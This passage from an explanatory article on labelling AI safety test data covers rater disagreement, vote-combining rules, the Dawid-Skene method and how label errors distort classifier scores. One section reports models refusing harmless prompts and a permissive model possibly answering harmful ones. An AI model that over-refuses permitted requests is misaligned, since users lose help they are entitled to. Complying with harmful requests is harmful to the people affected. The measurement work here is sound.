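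Submitters in effect claimed that the prompt in each pair was safe and the image was unsafe. The panel rated the image unsafe in 70.5% of pairs and the prompt safe in 52.5%. It agreed with both claims in only about 31% of pairs, according to the published breakdown. An item counted as safe only if at least three of the five raters called it safe, so "unsure" votes pushed items towards unsafe. This raised the figure for images and lowered the one for prompts.

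Careless rating can't explain so many rejections. One item in ten was a check item with an expected answer, which the raters matched 92% of the time for images and 82% for prompts. If five raters each misjudge 18% of prompts independently, their majority misjudges about 4%. A collection of truly safe prompts would therefore have come out about 96% safe, whereas this one came out 52.5% safe. The check items may have been easier than the rest, and the match rates measure only agreement with the answers the organisers expected. Still, most of the conflict probably reflects a consistent difference in judgement between submitters and raters.

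How far the panel supported the submitters depended heavily on the type of harm.

| Type of harm in the image | Submitters | At least one rater | At least three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |

These totals give only upper limits on agreement, because raters and submitters may have picked different images. A majority of raters upheld at most 94% of the labels for sexual content, 66% of those for violence and less than 1% of those for bias. Anyone can see nudity, but a stereotype is easier to recognise for someone who knows the group. Quaye and colleagues suspect that personal background explains the disagreement over bias, and acknowledge that their raters were probably less diverse than the participants.

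The submitters had an incentive to enter doubtful pairs. A participant earned 0.2 points for each rater who found the prompt safe and the image unsafe, and the points added up on a public leaderboard, so participants had little to lose by submitting a pair they were unsure about. One participant submitted 566 pairs, more than a third of the total, so the overall rates depend a good deal on that person's judgement.

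The question about targeted groups shows most clearly that people can interpret the same wording differently. Submitters marked body type as a target in 86 images, while at least three raters marked it in 1,351, or 89% of the collection. For age, the counts were 89 and 1,173. The form's examples of body type included "thin", "attractive" and hair colour, so the raters probably ticked every trait they could see in the picture, while the submitters ticked the ones under attack. This kind of disagreement comes from different readings of the question, not from when the labelling was done or from carelessness.

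The raters also saw the image next to the prompt. They rated 82% of the images unsafe when they had rated the prompt unsafe, and 60% when they had rated it safe. A shocking picture may have made its prompt look worse, but risky prompts may also produce more unsafe pictures. These figures can't distinguish between the two explanations, so the 52.5% might have been different if the panel had seen only the prompts.

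### Endorsing a supplied label

Two teams that built prompts to a specification asked people to confirm the design labels. For *How I Aligned Your Model*, a multilingual safety dataset, safety professionals completed 15 questionnaires in 11 languages. Each questionnaire contained 40 labelled prompts, half harmful and half benign, and the professionals judged whether each label matched what the prompt requested.

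| Answer | Harmful label | Benign label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 273 (91.0%) | 196 (65.3%) |
| Incorrect | 11 (3.7%) | 57 (19.0%) |
| Unsure | 8 (2.7%) | 37 (12.3%) |
| Skipped | 8 (2.7%) | 10 (3.3%) |

Experts who had not seen these labels might have reproduced fewer of them, since people tend to accept a label they are shown. This tendency makes the experts' 57 outright rejections of benign labels stronger evidence against those labels.

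The way the team produced the benign prompts explains much of the difference. It took a harmful request and replaced the words that made it harmful with harmless ones. Some of the results still read like a softened or fictional version of the original. The team also told the experts in the questionnaire that words like "fictional" or "for research" don't determine the label, which gave them a reason to discount such framing. Some experts commented that a disputed prompt could be harmful in a particular situation. The harmful prompts' labels were easier to confirm because those prompts came from requests that were already harmful.

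Acceptance also varied between languages. Respondents confirmed 79 of 80 labels in English and the same number in German, but only 22 of 40 in Greek and 24 of 40 in Croatian. The Greek prompts scored lowest for natural wording, so clumsy text may have obscured their meaning. However, with only one or two respondents per language, the effect of a bad translation can't be distinguished from that of a strict expert. Two Ukrainian speakers who judged the same 40 prompts gave the same answer on 27, and their kappa was zero.

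Disputed benign labels can make over-refusal look worse than it is. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, refused 31.8% of the benign prompts in one of the dataset's tests. Suppose 19% of those prompts were really harmful and the model refused all of them. Then out of every 100 prompts, it refused 12.8 of the 81 harmless ones, so its true over-refusal rate would be about 16%. If it refused harmful and harmless prompts equally often, the rate would still be 31.8%.

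The same mistake makes a permissive model look better than it is. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, refused only 3.5% of the prompts. If 19% were harmful, it must have answered at least four-fifths of those, and its excellent score would partly reflect compliance with harmful requests.

The 19% may be too high for this purpose, because the experts' questionnaires may have included requests that call for a partial answer, which the over-refusal test left out. But similar problems may affect other benchmarks. The team used a language model to check OR-Bench, a popular test of over-refusal, and it classified around 20% of the benchmark's supposedly harmless prompts as harmful.

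Even the dual-use labels in OpenSafeIntent had a 97.8% approval rate, but Uppaal and colleagues had already filtered out most of the doubtful cases. Their four annotators also saw all three versions of a task side by side, which makes each version easier to classify. To confirm a dual-use label, they only had to agree that the prompt had a plausible innocent use and a plausible harmful one. The annotators were computer science undergraduates, and two had helped with the early stages of the project.

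The same four people agreed less when they had to produce their own judgements. They scored the harm in a model's responses to 120 prompts on a scale from 0 to 3. One annotator's score typically differed from the average of the other three by 0.56 points for dual-use prompts, 0.27 for benign ones and 0.26 for malicious ones. This doesn't contradict the 97.8%, because scoring a response is a different task from labelling a prompt, but it suggests that dual-use prompts are harder to judge than the near-unanimous endorsement implies.

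The gap between 65.3% and 97.8% reflects how the two teams filtered their prompts and asked the question more than whether panels can be trusted to correct design labels. Both teams could test the panels' reliability by removing the labels, shuffling the prompts and giving them to new raters.

### Writers and readers

Some sarcasm research records what the writer of a text meant, which prompt datasets rarely do. For *iSarcasm* (2019), the writers of 459 tweets labelled them as sarcastic or not, and three readers then labelled each tweet independently of the writer.

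| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Writer: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Writer: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

The majority of readers missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets (30%). They labelled 111 tweets sarcastic, but the writers hadn't intended 50 of those (45%) as sarcasm. Kappa between any two readers was only 0.36 to 0.39, but kappa between the majority and the writers was about 0.51, calculated from the counts in the table. Combining votes probably cancelled some of the readers' errors. Nobody could have identified the 76 tweets the majority misjudged, though, without the writers' labels.

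*iSarcasm* concludes that third-party labels for sarcasm should not be trusted. This is fair if the aim is to record what writers intended, but third-party labels are the better measure of how an audience will take a tweet.

Twitter users sometimes tag their own tweets as sarcastic, which amounts to an author label fixed at the time of writing. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) compared such tags with the labels in an existing collection. Of 509 tweets that annotators had called non-sarcastic, 217 (43%) carried a sarcasm tag. That share depends on how many tagged tweets the collection contained, and a tag is imperfect evidence of intent. But a disagreement this large makes it hard to treat the two labels as noisy measurements of the same thing.

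Neither comparison isolates the effect of timing. Readers who saw a tweet a minute after it was posted would still lack the writer's knowledge, so most of the gap would probably remain.

The gap could be wider for prompts, because sarcastic writers usually want someone to get the joke, whereas someone who wants a dangerous answer has a reason to hide their purpose. That motive also limits author labels. A tester paid to attack a model can say honestly what a prompt was for, but a real user with bad intentions is unlikely to label the request as malicious.

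### Panel diagnosis in medicine

*Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) points out that most medical conditions lack a single error-free test. Researchers measuring the accuracy of a new test therefore sometimes ask a panel of experts to decide each patient's diagnosis. The panel's decision serves as the reference label, and any errors in it carry over into the measured accuracy of the test.

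*The LEADING guideline*, a set of reporting standards for such panels, covers a method called "longitudinal expert all data", in which experts use information gathered over time. Waiting can improve a diagnosis because a disease that was already present in June, but that the first doctor could not detect, may be clear to experts who meet in December.

As in medicine, later evidence can help a panel judge intent, because a user's later conduct can indicate what they meant by a prompt. But a panel that meets in December has no such advantage in judging whether a June message breached policy, because later events don't change the wording of the message or of the June policy. The panel may even be less reliable than a prospective labeller if it applies the December policy by mistake.

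The guideline's working group also left out panels that met to choose a treatment, because that isn't the same as assessing a patient. Prompt panels often mix assessing a request, such as judging whether it seeks a weapon, with choosing a response, such as deciding whether a model should answer.

Medical panels can also go wrong when the result of the test under study is part of the evidence for the diagnosis. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* (Handels, Wolfs and colleagues, 2014) covers this problem, which is called incorporation bias. It could also distort the evaluation of a safety classifier. If a classifier is right on 80% of prompts and a panel is right on 90%, with unrelated errors, they will agree on 74%, so the classifier will look slightly worse than it is. If the panel sees the classifier's verdicts and adopts them for a random half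 of the prompts, they will agree on 87%, so the classifier will look better than it is, and the panel's own accuracy will fall to 85%.

In medicine, a "retrospective" study is usually one built from existing records. It includes only patients whom somebody had already decided to test, and this selection can distort the results no matter when the panel meets. A finding that retrospective studies overstate a test's accuracy therefore doesn't show what happens when raters read old prompts. The closest equivalent for prompts is a panel that sees only the traffic a filter has flagged.

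Evaluators have no equivalent of the biopsy or autopsy that doctors can often use to check a panel's diagnosis later. Whether a prompt is harmful depends partly on a definition that someone has to choose.

### Which label for which property

The writer is the best source on a prompt's intent, provided they have no reason to lie. An evaluator who hires testers should have them record the purpose of each prompt when they write it, because a panel can't recover it reliably. Readers missed 30% of sarcastic tweets, which is a warning about this problem but not an estimate of how often panels would misjudge prompts. A design label is weaker evidence than the writer's record because the finished text may not match the specification. Real users' own accounts of their intent would be worth little. For their prompts, a moderator who has the whole conversation can judge intent better than a panel that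 has only one message. A panel may judge better than the moderator if it has the same conversation and also learns reliably what the user did next.

The case for panel labels is strongest when they describe a prompt's content, because the subject and wording are still visible after two years and several raters can correct each other's mistakes. The competition results fit this, since raters and submitters were much closer on nudity than on stereotypes. However, the advantage comes from having several raters, so a team could get the same advantage by having several people label new prompts. Delay could still make labels less reliable if slang has gone out of use, or more reliable if a code word has since become widely known.

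Neither panel labels nor prospective labels are clearly more reliable for identifying policy breaches. A moderator who labels a prompt when it arrives knows the policy in force and may remember details that were never recorded. A panel can take more time and outvote individual mistakes, but it needs the old policy and the complete record. None of the comparisons above directly tests which labels are more reliable. Submitters and raters interpreted the same form very differently, which suggests that both groups of labellers should practise on the same examples before anyone compares their labels.

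A label fixed when a prompt arrives can only forecast the consequences. A panel that knows the outcome has better information about what happened, though hindsight bias can distort its view of how likely the harm looked beforehand. Ganguli and colleagues collected ratings of a narrower consequence, whether the model said something bad, which reviewers can see in the transcript. The reviewers' higher agreement gives some reason to prefer a panel for this purpose, but it doesn't show that the panel was right more often than the authors.

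None of these studies had authors label their own prompts twice, or had moderators relabel old prompts from a frozen file without seeing their first answers. Such relabelling would provide the most basic and most useful evidence now missing. Companies that keep arrival labels already have the first set. They could give a random sample of those prompts back to the same team of moderators, with the original policy but without the labels, and count how many labels change.

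## How are several raters' labels combined?

A team with several raters has to combine their votes into a single reference label or use a scoring method that doesn't need one. The rule for combining votes can decide the label. If two of five raters answer "harmful", one "harmless" and two "unsure", counting "unsure" as "harmless" makes the prompt harmless by three votes to two, but ignoring the "unsure" votes makes it harmful by two to one.

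### Majority vote

If three raters are each right on 80% of prompts and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right on 89.6%, because all three are right on 51.2% and exactly two are right on another 38.4%. The majority is right on 94.2% with five raters and 96.7% with seven, so each extra pair helps less than the one before. If all five raters make the same errors, their majority is right on 80% of prompts, the same as a single rater.

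Real panels fall somewhere in between, because some prompts mislead most readers. Suppose each rater is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the prompts but only 40% of the time on the rest. Each rater's average is still 80%, but the majority of five is now right on 85.7% of prompts rather than 94.2%. On the misleading prompts, adding raters lowers accuracy from 40% for one rater to 31.7% for a majority of five, and a very large panel would get nearly all of them wrong.

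A team can also require more or fewer votes than a majority. The table shows the effect for five independent raters who are each right 80% of the time on both kinds of prompt.

| "Harmful" votes needed | Harmful prompts labelled harmful | Harmless prompts labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 32.8% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 94.2% |

A low threshold suits a company that wants to miss as few dangerous messages as possible. It would make a test of over-refusal unreliable, because a single mistaken vote would label a harmless prompt as harmful.

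Even under the majority rule, more than half of the "harmful" labels can be wrong when harmful prompts are rare. In a pool of 1,000 prompts with 50 harmful ones, the rule would correctly label about 47 as harmful, but it would also mislabel about 55 of the 950 harmless prompts.

### Ties

Panels with an even number of raters can tie. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, six people labelled the topic of 200 prompts and answered five yes-or-no questions about each, none of them about harmfulness. The answer with the most votes became the reference label. If two answers tied for the most votes, the prompt was not scored on that question but still counted for the others.

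The raters tied 20 times on whether a prompt was framed as learning or research, 17 times on whether it asked for a specific method and 10 times on whether it asked for step-by-step instructions. They tied five times on topic and once on each of the two remaining questions. Six independent raters who are right 80% of the time would tie on about 16 yes-or-no answers in 200, so these counts don't prove that the prompts were unusually ambiguous. The forms may also have contributed to the ties on learning or research, because two raters had a single box for both, while the other four had a box for each, and a tick in either counted as yes.

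Leaving out ties affects the score. The language model under test matched the reference on 135 (75.0%) of the 180 prompts that had a label for learning or research. If a further vote had settled the 20 ties, its score could have been anywhere from 67.5% to 77.5%.

Teams can handle ties in other ways, each with a drawback. Tossing a coin keeps every prompt but adds noise, and counting ties as harmful makes the labels stricter. A seventh rater would settle every two-way tie, but that person alone would then decide the labels for the hardest prompts.

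### Adjudication

In adjudication, raters discuss the prompts on which they disagree, or a further rater decides. Calling in a third rater only for disagreements takes fewer ratings than having three people label every prompt. Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time disagree on 32% of prompts, so the team needs an average of 2.32 ratings per prompt instead of three. If the third rater doesn't know how the others voted, the labels are the same as with a majority vote of three. An expert adjudicator who is right 95% of the time would raise accuracy from 89.6% to 94.4%. However, the adjudicator never sees the 4% of prompts on which the first two raters agree on the wrong answer.

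Adjudication also gives some people more say than others. *Before the Labels* (Garg, Rao and colleagues, 2026) examines ScAN, a dataset of hospital notes labelled for suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. One trained annotator labelled the notes, and a supervising physician reviewed 330 of the 12,759 (2.6%). Where the two disagreed, the physician's label replaced the annotator's. That makes sense if the physician knows more, but it leaves no way to tell how often a second physician would have chosen a different label.

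When raters discuss a prompt, the final label may be the view of the most senior rater or of whoever argues longest. A team can check for this by recording each rater's vote before the discussion. If one rater's first vote matches the final label in nine disputes out of ten, the team has in effect adopted that rater's labels.

### Estimating each rater's errors

Majority vote gives a careful rater and a careless one the same weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that uses only the votes to estimate each rater's reliability. In their model, each rater has an error rate for each true class. For prompts, these are the share of harmful prompts the rater calls harmless and the share of harmless prompts the rater calls harmful.

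Nobody knows the true classes or the error rates at the start. The algorithm begins with a guess at the classes, such as the majority labels, and alternates between two steps:

1. Take the current classes as correct and work out each rater's error rates.
2. Take those error rates as correct and work out the probability that each prompt is harmful.

The second step uses this formula:

probability of harmful = H / (H + S)

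H is the share of prompts that are harmful, multiplied by each rater's probability of voting as they did on a harmful prompt. S is the same product for harmless prompts. The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Here is one round with three raters and ten prompts.

| Prompts | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | harmful | harmful | harmless | harmful |
| 4–6 | harmful | harmless | harmful | harmful |
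| 7 | harmful | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| 8–10 | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless |

The majority labels make six prompts harmful and four harmless. Measured against them, A caught all six harmful prompts, while B and C each missed three. A called one of the four harmless prompts harmful, and B and C made no such mistake. For prompt 7, this gives:

- H = 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15
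- S = 0.4 × 0.25 × 1 × 1 = 0.10

The probability that prompt 7 is harmful is therefore 0.15 / 0.25, or 0.60, which overturns the majority vote. B and C seem to miss half of all harmful prompts, so their two votes for "harmless" are weak evidence. The other nine prompts keep their labels. A second round raises the probability for prompt 7 to 0.83, and further rounds bring it close to 1.

Ten prompts are too few to justify such certainty, since rater A may just be quick to call things harmful. The method needs raters who have each labelled many prompts in common with others, so it would have had little usable data in the study by Ferrao and colleagues, where most prompts had only one rater.

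Dawid and Skene assume that every prompt has one true class and that a rater is equally likely to get any prompt in that class wrong. Neither assumption is realistic for prompts, because some have no agreed answer and disguised requests are harder to label than blunt ones. They also assume that raters make mistakes independently, which is not true when raters share a misunderstanding.

Suppose B and C believe that a request presented as fiction is always harmless, while A applies the policy correctly. Of 100 prompts, 40 are openly harmful, 40 are harmless and 20 are harmful requests presented as fiction. All three raters label the first 80 correctly, but B and C outvote A on the 20 fictional ones. Measured against the majority labels, B and C have made no errors, and A has wrongly called 20 of 60 harmless prompts harmful. Since B and C never seem to miss a harmful prompt, H is zero for the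 fictional ones and they stay labelled harmless. The calculation ends there and rates A as the least reliable, although A labelled every prompt correctly.

In the ten-prompt example, B and C missed different prompts, so the team could find their mistakes by comparing votes. When both miss the same prompts, labelling more prompts of that kind only makes the wrong answer look better supported. The team then needs information from outside the panel, such as the policy authors' rulings on a few dozen of the fictional prompts.

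### Keeping the votes

A team can also keep the distribution of votes instead of reducing it to one label. Korn and Welty (2026) point out in *Building better AI benchmarks* that two prompts can have the same majority label even when raters were much more divided on one of them.

Keeping the distribution of votes changes how a classifier is scored. If six out of ten raters call a prompt harmful, a classifier that flags it gets full credit against the majority label, and one that doesn't gets none. A common way to score against the distribution instead is total variation, which for two classes is the gap between the panel's share of "harmful" votes and the classifier's estimated probability of harm. An estimate of 0.6 is then exactly right, an estimate of 1 is off by 0.4, and an estimate of 0 is off by 0.6. This is fair if opinion really is divided, but if the four "harmless" votes were mistakes,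 it penalises a classifier for correctly estimating a probability of 1.

Small panels give a poor estimate of how all potential raters would label a prompt. If 60% of all potential raters would call a prompt harmful, 32% of randomly chosen panels of five would vote "harmless" by majority. A panel's share of "harmful" votes would typically differ from the true 60% by 22 percentage points with five raters and by 8 with 40.

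### A class for contested prompts

Adding a third class is a compromise between one label and a full distribution. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier Alibaba released in 2025, has a "controversial" class between "safe" and "unsafe" for content whose harmfulness depends on context or the application's standards. Users can treat this class as unsafe under a strict policy or as safe under a lenient one.

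Raters can split on an uncontroversial prompt because some of them misread it. Five independent raters who are each right 80% of the time will split three to two on about a quarter of prompts, even if every prompt has a clear answer. A class based on narrow votes therefore mixes these prompts with controversial ones.

How contested prompts are treated can change a classifier's results considerably. For example, a test might contain 300 harmful, 600 harmless and 100 contested prompts, of which a classifier flags 270, 30 and 50 respectively.

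| Treatment of contested prompts | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as harmful | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| Count as harmless | 90.0% | 11.4% |
| Leave out | 90.0% | 5.0% |

The classifier's figures in both columns are better when the contested prompts are left out. A report is more informative if it gives those two figures and adds that the classifier flagged half of the contested prompts.

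### Counting "unsure" as "no"

Some teams let annotators answer "unsure" and later merge that answer with "no". In ScAN, for example, annotators could label a possible suicide attempt as "unsure", and a companion classifier, ScANER, merged these labels with "negative".

Garg and colleagues checked whether the wording of the notes supports this. They found language expressing uncertainty in 17.1% of the 2,237 passages labelled "unsure", compared with 1.7% of those about intentional self-harm. Most "unsure" passages also don't read like denials, since only 6.8% contained a negation, compared with 65.2% of passages with the separate label for patients who had no suicidal thoughts.

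Merging "unsure" with the negative label trains a classifier to treat unclear cases as negative. Garg and colleagues expect such a classifier to give less trustworthy probabilities on ambiguous notes, where clinicians most need help, but they didn't train one to test this. They recommend keeping "unsure" separate or, failing that, reporting performance on each original category before and after merging.

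Merging "unsure" labels into "not suicidal" can lead a developer to choose the worse classifier. Suppose raters label 50 of 1,000 messages as suicidal, 50 as "unsure" and 900 as not suicidal, and half of the "unsure" messages really are suicidal. A cautious classifier that flags all the messages labelled suicidal or "unsure" is right about 75 of the 100, but its precision under the merged labels is only 50%. A classifier that flags only the 50 clear cases gets a perfect score under those labels, even though it misses 25 suicidal messages.

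### Dropping contested items

Rao and colleagues dropped only the WildGuardTest items on which no two raters agreed, but some teams drop every item without a unanimous vote. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a language model's response would be harmful, using the model's internal state just after it generated the first token (a word or part of one). Three other language models judged each finished response, and the main experiments used only the responses on which all three agreed.

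This removed 236 of Llama-3.1-8B's 731 responses to ToxicChat prompts (32%) and 115 of Qwen3-8B's 731 (16%). If a classifier were right on 95% of the remaining Llama responses and 60% of the removed ones, its published accuracy would be 95%, but its accuracy on the original pool would be 84%.

The removal also roughly halved the share of Qwen's responses labelled harmful. A majority vote would have labelled 98 of 731 responses harmful (13.4%), compared with 42 of the 616 left after the removal (6.8%). A response with two "harmful" votes out of three is probably less blatant than one with three, so the removal mainly excluded subtler harmful responses.

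The effect was stronger for Qwen's responses to HarmEval, a collection of harmful prompts. A majority vote would have labelled 46 of 550 responses harmful, but only nine remained when the raters had to be unanimous. The published results are consistent with a test set of 94 responses containing one harmful response. One comparison classifier had an accuracy of 98.94% and an F1 of 49.73%. If F1 is averaged over the two classes, a program that labels all 94 responses harmless would get exactly those figures.

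Wang and colleagues analysed the removed responses separately, and their classifier's harm scores generally rose with the number of "harmful" votes. That is better than ignoring those responses, but the main results still describe only the clear cases. A team that drops contested items should report how many it dropped from each class and shouldn't present the score on the remaining items as an estimate for the original pool.

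### More prompts or more raters?

A team that can afford 5,000 ratings could collect one for each of 5,000 prompts or five for each of 1,000. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research, used a simulation to look for the best split.

They fitted statistical distributions to five sets of human labels. These covered toxic comments (Toxicity), the safety of chatbot conversations (DICES), offensive language in 21 countries (D3code) and two questions about job-related tweets (JobsQ1 and JobsQ3). They used these distributions to simulate a human panel's ratings and two models' answers. Model A's answers followed the same distribution as the panel's, and model B's followed a slightly altered one, so a good test should favour A. The table shows the smallest total number of ratings that reliably detected the difference,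 and how many ratings per item worked best with that total.

| Dataset | Majority labels: total ratings | Majority labels: per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| JobsQ1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| JobsQ3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For majority labels, one or two ratings per item were usually best. Only JobsQ3 needed more, probably because it has 12 possible answers and a small panel often can't show which is most common. In further simulations with invented data, the best number of ratings per item rose from one with two possible answers to 10 with five and 80 with 12. A team that labels prompts by type of harm may therefore need more raters than one that only separates harmful from harmless.

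The two measures give different results because the simulation also collects several answers per item from each model. With majority labels, only the most common answer counts, so B's occasional bad answers are outvoted and B catches up with A. Chance also affects the result more when there are fewer items. With 2,500 ratings on the Toxicity data, A beat B in 86% of runs when each item had one rating, but in 23% when 10 items had 250 ratings each. Total variation uses the share of each answer, so extra ratings make the difference between A and B clearer.

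This explanation doesn't apply to a safety classifier that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, because a majority of its answers would repeat any mistake. Spreading the ratings over more prompts can still help in comparing two such classifiers. Suppose one is right on 95% of prompts and the other on 90%, and raters are independently right 80% of the time. With 5,000 ratings for each classifier, the classifiers would match single ratings on 77% and 74% of prompts, a gap of about 3.5 standard errors. They would match majorities of five on 89.8% and 85.4%, a gap of about 3.0 standard errors. Single ratings are therefore slightly better for telling which classifier is more accurate, but they understate the accuracy of both by 16 to 18 points, compared with about 5 for majorities.

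The results for total variation also need caution. For DICES, 500 ratings at 80 per item cover about six conversations, and for JobsQ3, 250 ratings at 240 per item cover about one tweet. That may be enough to tell two simulated models apart, but six prompts are too few for a safety team to cover weapons, fraud and self-harm. Pandita and colleagues also didn't test their recommendations on newly collected labels, which they say was beyond their lab's budget.

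Their follow-up paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), complicates the advice to use few raters for majority labels. When they resampled real votes instead of drawing from fitted distributions, the best number of ratings per item for majority labels rose to 40 for DICES and 100 for D3code, and stayed at one only for Toxicity. The smallest sufficient budget for DICES rose from 1,000 to 5,000 ratings.

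They also accounted for the same person rating many items. In the Toxicity data, the same raters labelled batches of 20 comments, and allowing for this raised the smallest sufficient budget for majority labels from 500 to 2,500. A strict rater affects all 20 comments in a batch, so 20 labels from one person carry less information than 20 from different people.

Other studies also disagree about how many ratings to collect per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item can give more reproducible results than fewer.

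Because these results conflict, a team is better off running a pilot than copying a panel size from another dataset. It could have 20 people label the same 50 prompts, repeatedly draw panels of three and five from their votes, and count how often the majority label changes. If panels of three nearly always give the same label, the team can spend the rest of its budget on more prompts.

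## Should labels from different sources be pooled?

A test set may mix panel labels with design, author or arrival labels. An evaluator can pool them into one score, but that score will depend on how many prompts came from each source, and the labelling errors differ between sources. Separate scores for each source are the safer default. A pooled score is defensible if the evaluator has a reason for the weights and publishes them, or if a panel has checked a random sample of the prompts.

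### How label errors change a score

Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts are truly harmful, and a classifier has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. Suppose also that the reference labels have the same recall and false positive rate, and that their errors are unrelated to the classifier's.

| Prompts | Number | Flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, labelled harmful | 90 | 81 |
| Harmless, labelled harmful | 45 | 2.25 |
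| Harmful, labelled harmless | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless, labelled harmless | 855 | 42.75 |

The labels mark 135 prompts as harmful, and the classifier flags about 83 of them, so its recall appears to be 62%. Most of the apparent misses are harmless prompts that it correctly left unflagged. Even a perfect classifier would have a measured recall of only 67%, because only 90 of the 135 prompts are labelled correctly. The false positive rate barely changes, from 5% to 6%.

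The effect is this large because harmful prompts are rare. If 500 of the 1,000 prompts were harmful, the same classifier and equally good labels would give an apparent recall of 86%. An evaluator who compares a balanced, purpose-written collection with a sample of user logs could therefore find a 24-point gap in apparent recall even if the classifier and label quality were the same.

Shared errors raise the score instead. If the classifier and the labels miss the same 10 harmful prompts and wrongly mark the same 45 harmless ones as harmful, measured recall is 100%. If they share half of their errors, it is about 80%, and if they share more than about three-quarters, it exceeds the true 90%. Shared errors are likely when developers train a classifier on labels from the panel that also labelled the test set, or when the same language model helps to produce both. The score alone doesn't show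 whether it is too high or too low.

### A ceiling on measurable performance

Label errors also limit how well any classifier can appear to perform. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, tested language models on 50,000 comments labelled by Google's policy raters, who had found that 40,000 broke one of four policies and 10,000 broke none. To check the labels, two researchers relabelled 100 comments from each of the five groups, and a third helped to settle disagreements.

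Thomas and colleagues thought that between 0% and 2% of the comments in each violating group were acceptable, and that 8% of the comments labelled acceptable broke a policy. If they were right, the test would mark a flawless model wrong on these mislabelled comments. They therefore put the highest measurable recall at 98% to 100% and the highest measurable precision at 92%.

The precision ceiling applies to their tests, in which half the comments were violations. In a more typical stream of 1,000 comments, suppose 50 are correctly labelled as violations and 8% of the other 950 are violations wrongly labelled as acceptable. A flawless model would flag the 50 and the 76 mislabelled comments, but its precision measured against these labels would be only 40%. The error rate is probably lower for ordinary comments, because many in the sample came close to breaking a policy, but even a much lower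 rate would distort measured precision when violations are rare.

One model exceeded the supposed ceiling, with a precision of 99.0% on election misinformation. This is probably because the 8% covers all four policies together, while each test covered only one, so a mislabelled insult doesn't count against a model tested on election misinformation. The ceiling is also uncertain because it rests on eight comments out of 100, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 15%. The researchers also weren't trained policy raters and, unlike the original raters, couldn't see the surrounding conversation. Without that context, they marked another 15% of the acceptable comments as impossible to judge.

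### How pooling reverses a ranking

Even if every label is correct, the mix of sources can determine which classifier scores higher on the pooled set. For example, if classifier X does better on design-labelled prompts and classifier Y does better on panel-labelled ones, X may rank first only because the set contains more design-labelled prompts.

| Recall | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Design-labelled prompts | 95% | 90% |
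| Panel-labelled prompts | 60% | 80% |
| Pooled, 90% design and 10% panel | 91.5% | 89% |
| Pooled, equal parts | 77.5% | 85% |

X leads with the first mix and Y with the second. They tie at 88% when design-labelled prompts make up 80% of the harmful ones. Only harmful prompts count towards recall, and their balance between sources can shift even if the whole collection keeps the same proportions, for example when an evaluator adds harmless prompts from one source and harmful ones from the other.

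Comparing pooled scores from different test sets is even riskier. A third classifier with 97% recall on design-labelled prompts and 62% on panel-labelled ones is better than X on both. But if its developer reports 79.5% on a test with equal numbers of each, and X's developer reports 91.5% on a test with 90% design-labelled prompts, the third classifier will look much worse than X.

Neither mix in the table is right by default. An equal split is arbitrary, and so is a mix of mostly design-labelled prompts. These prompts often make up most of a collection because a language model can write them easily, so their share doesn't indicate how often users will send such prompts.

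The gap between X's 95% and 60% also has two possible explanations. The panel's labels may contain more errors, or the panel may have read harder prompts. To tell them apart, a team needs both kinds of label on the same prompts.

### Two labels on the same items

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *SoundnessBench*, using research proposals instead of prompts. They extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and asked 12 language models whether each planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis. The first set of labels came from the conference's reviewers, who had scored the full papers, including the results. For 327 proposals, an expert who saw only the hypothesis and the plan provided a second label. The team then scored the same model answers against each set.

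| Average of 12 models | Reviewers' labels | Experts' labels | Proposals on which both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on weak proposals | 34.7% | 35.2% | 36.7% |
| Recall on sound proposals | 83.5% | 91.2% | 92.1% |

Recall on weak proposals, the share of them that the models rejected, barely changed between the two sets of labels. The main finding, that models approve about 65% of weak proposals, therefore doesn't depend on which set is used. The two sets did not closely match, however. Readers can work out the counts from the recall figures that Ho and colleagues publish for each model.

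| | Expert: weak | Expert: sound |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: weak | 191 | 17 |
| Reviewers: sound | 50 | 69 |

Experts and reviewers disagreed on 67 of the 327 proposals (20%), and kappa was about 0.53. Experts rejected 50 of the 119 proposals that reviewers had rated sound.

These 50 proposals explain why only one recall figure changed much. On average, the models approved about 72% of them, compared with 63% of the proposals that both sources labelled weak and 92% of those that both labelled sound. Because the models treated the 50 much like weak proposals, moving them into the weak group hardly changed recall there. Moving them out of the sound group removed many of the models' rejections, which raised recall on sound proposals.

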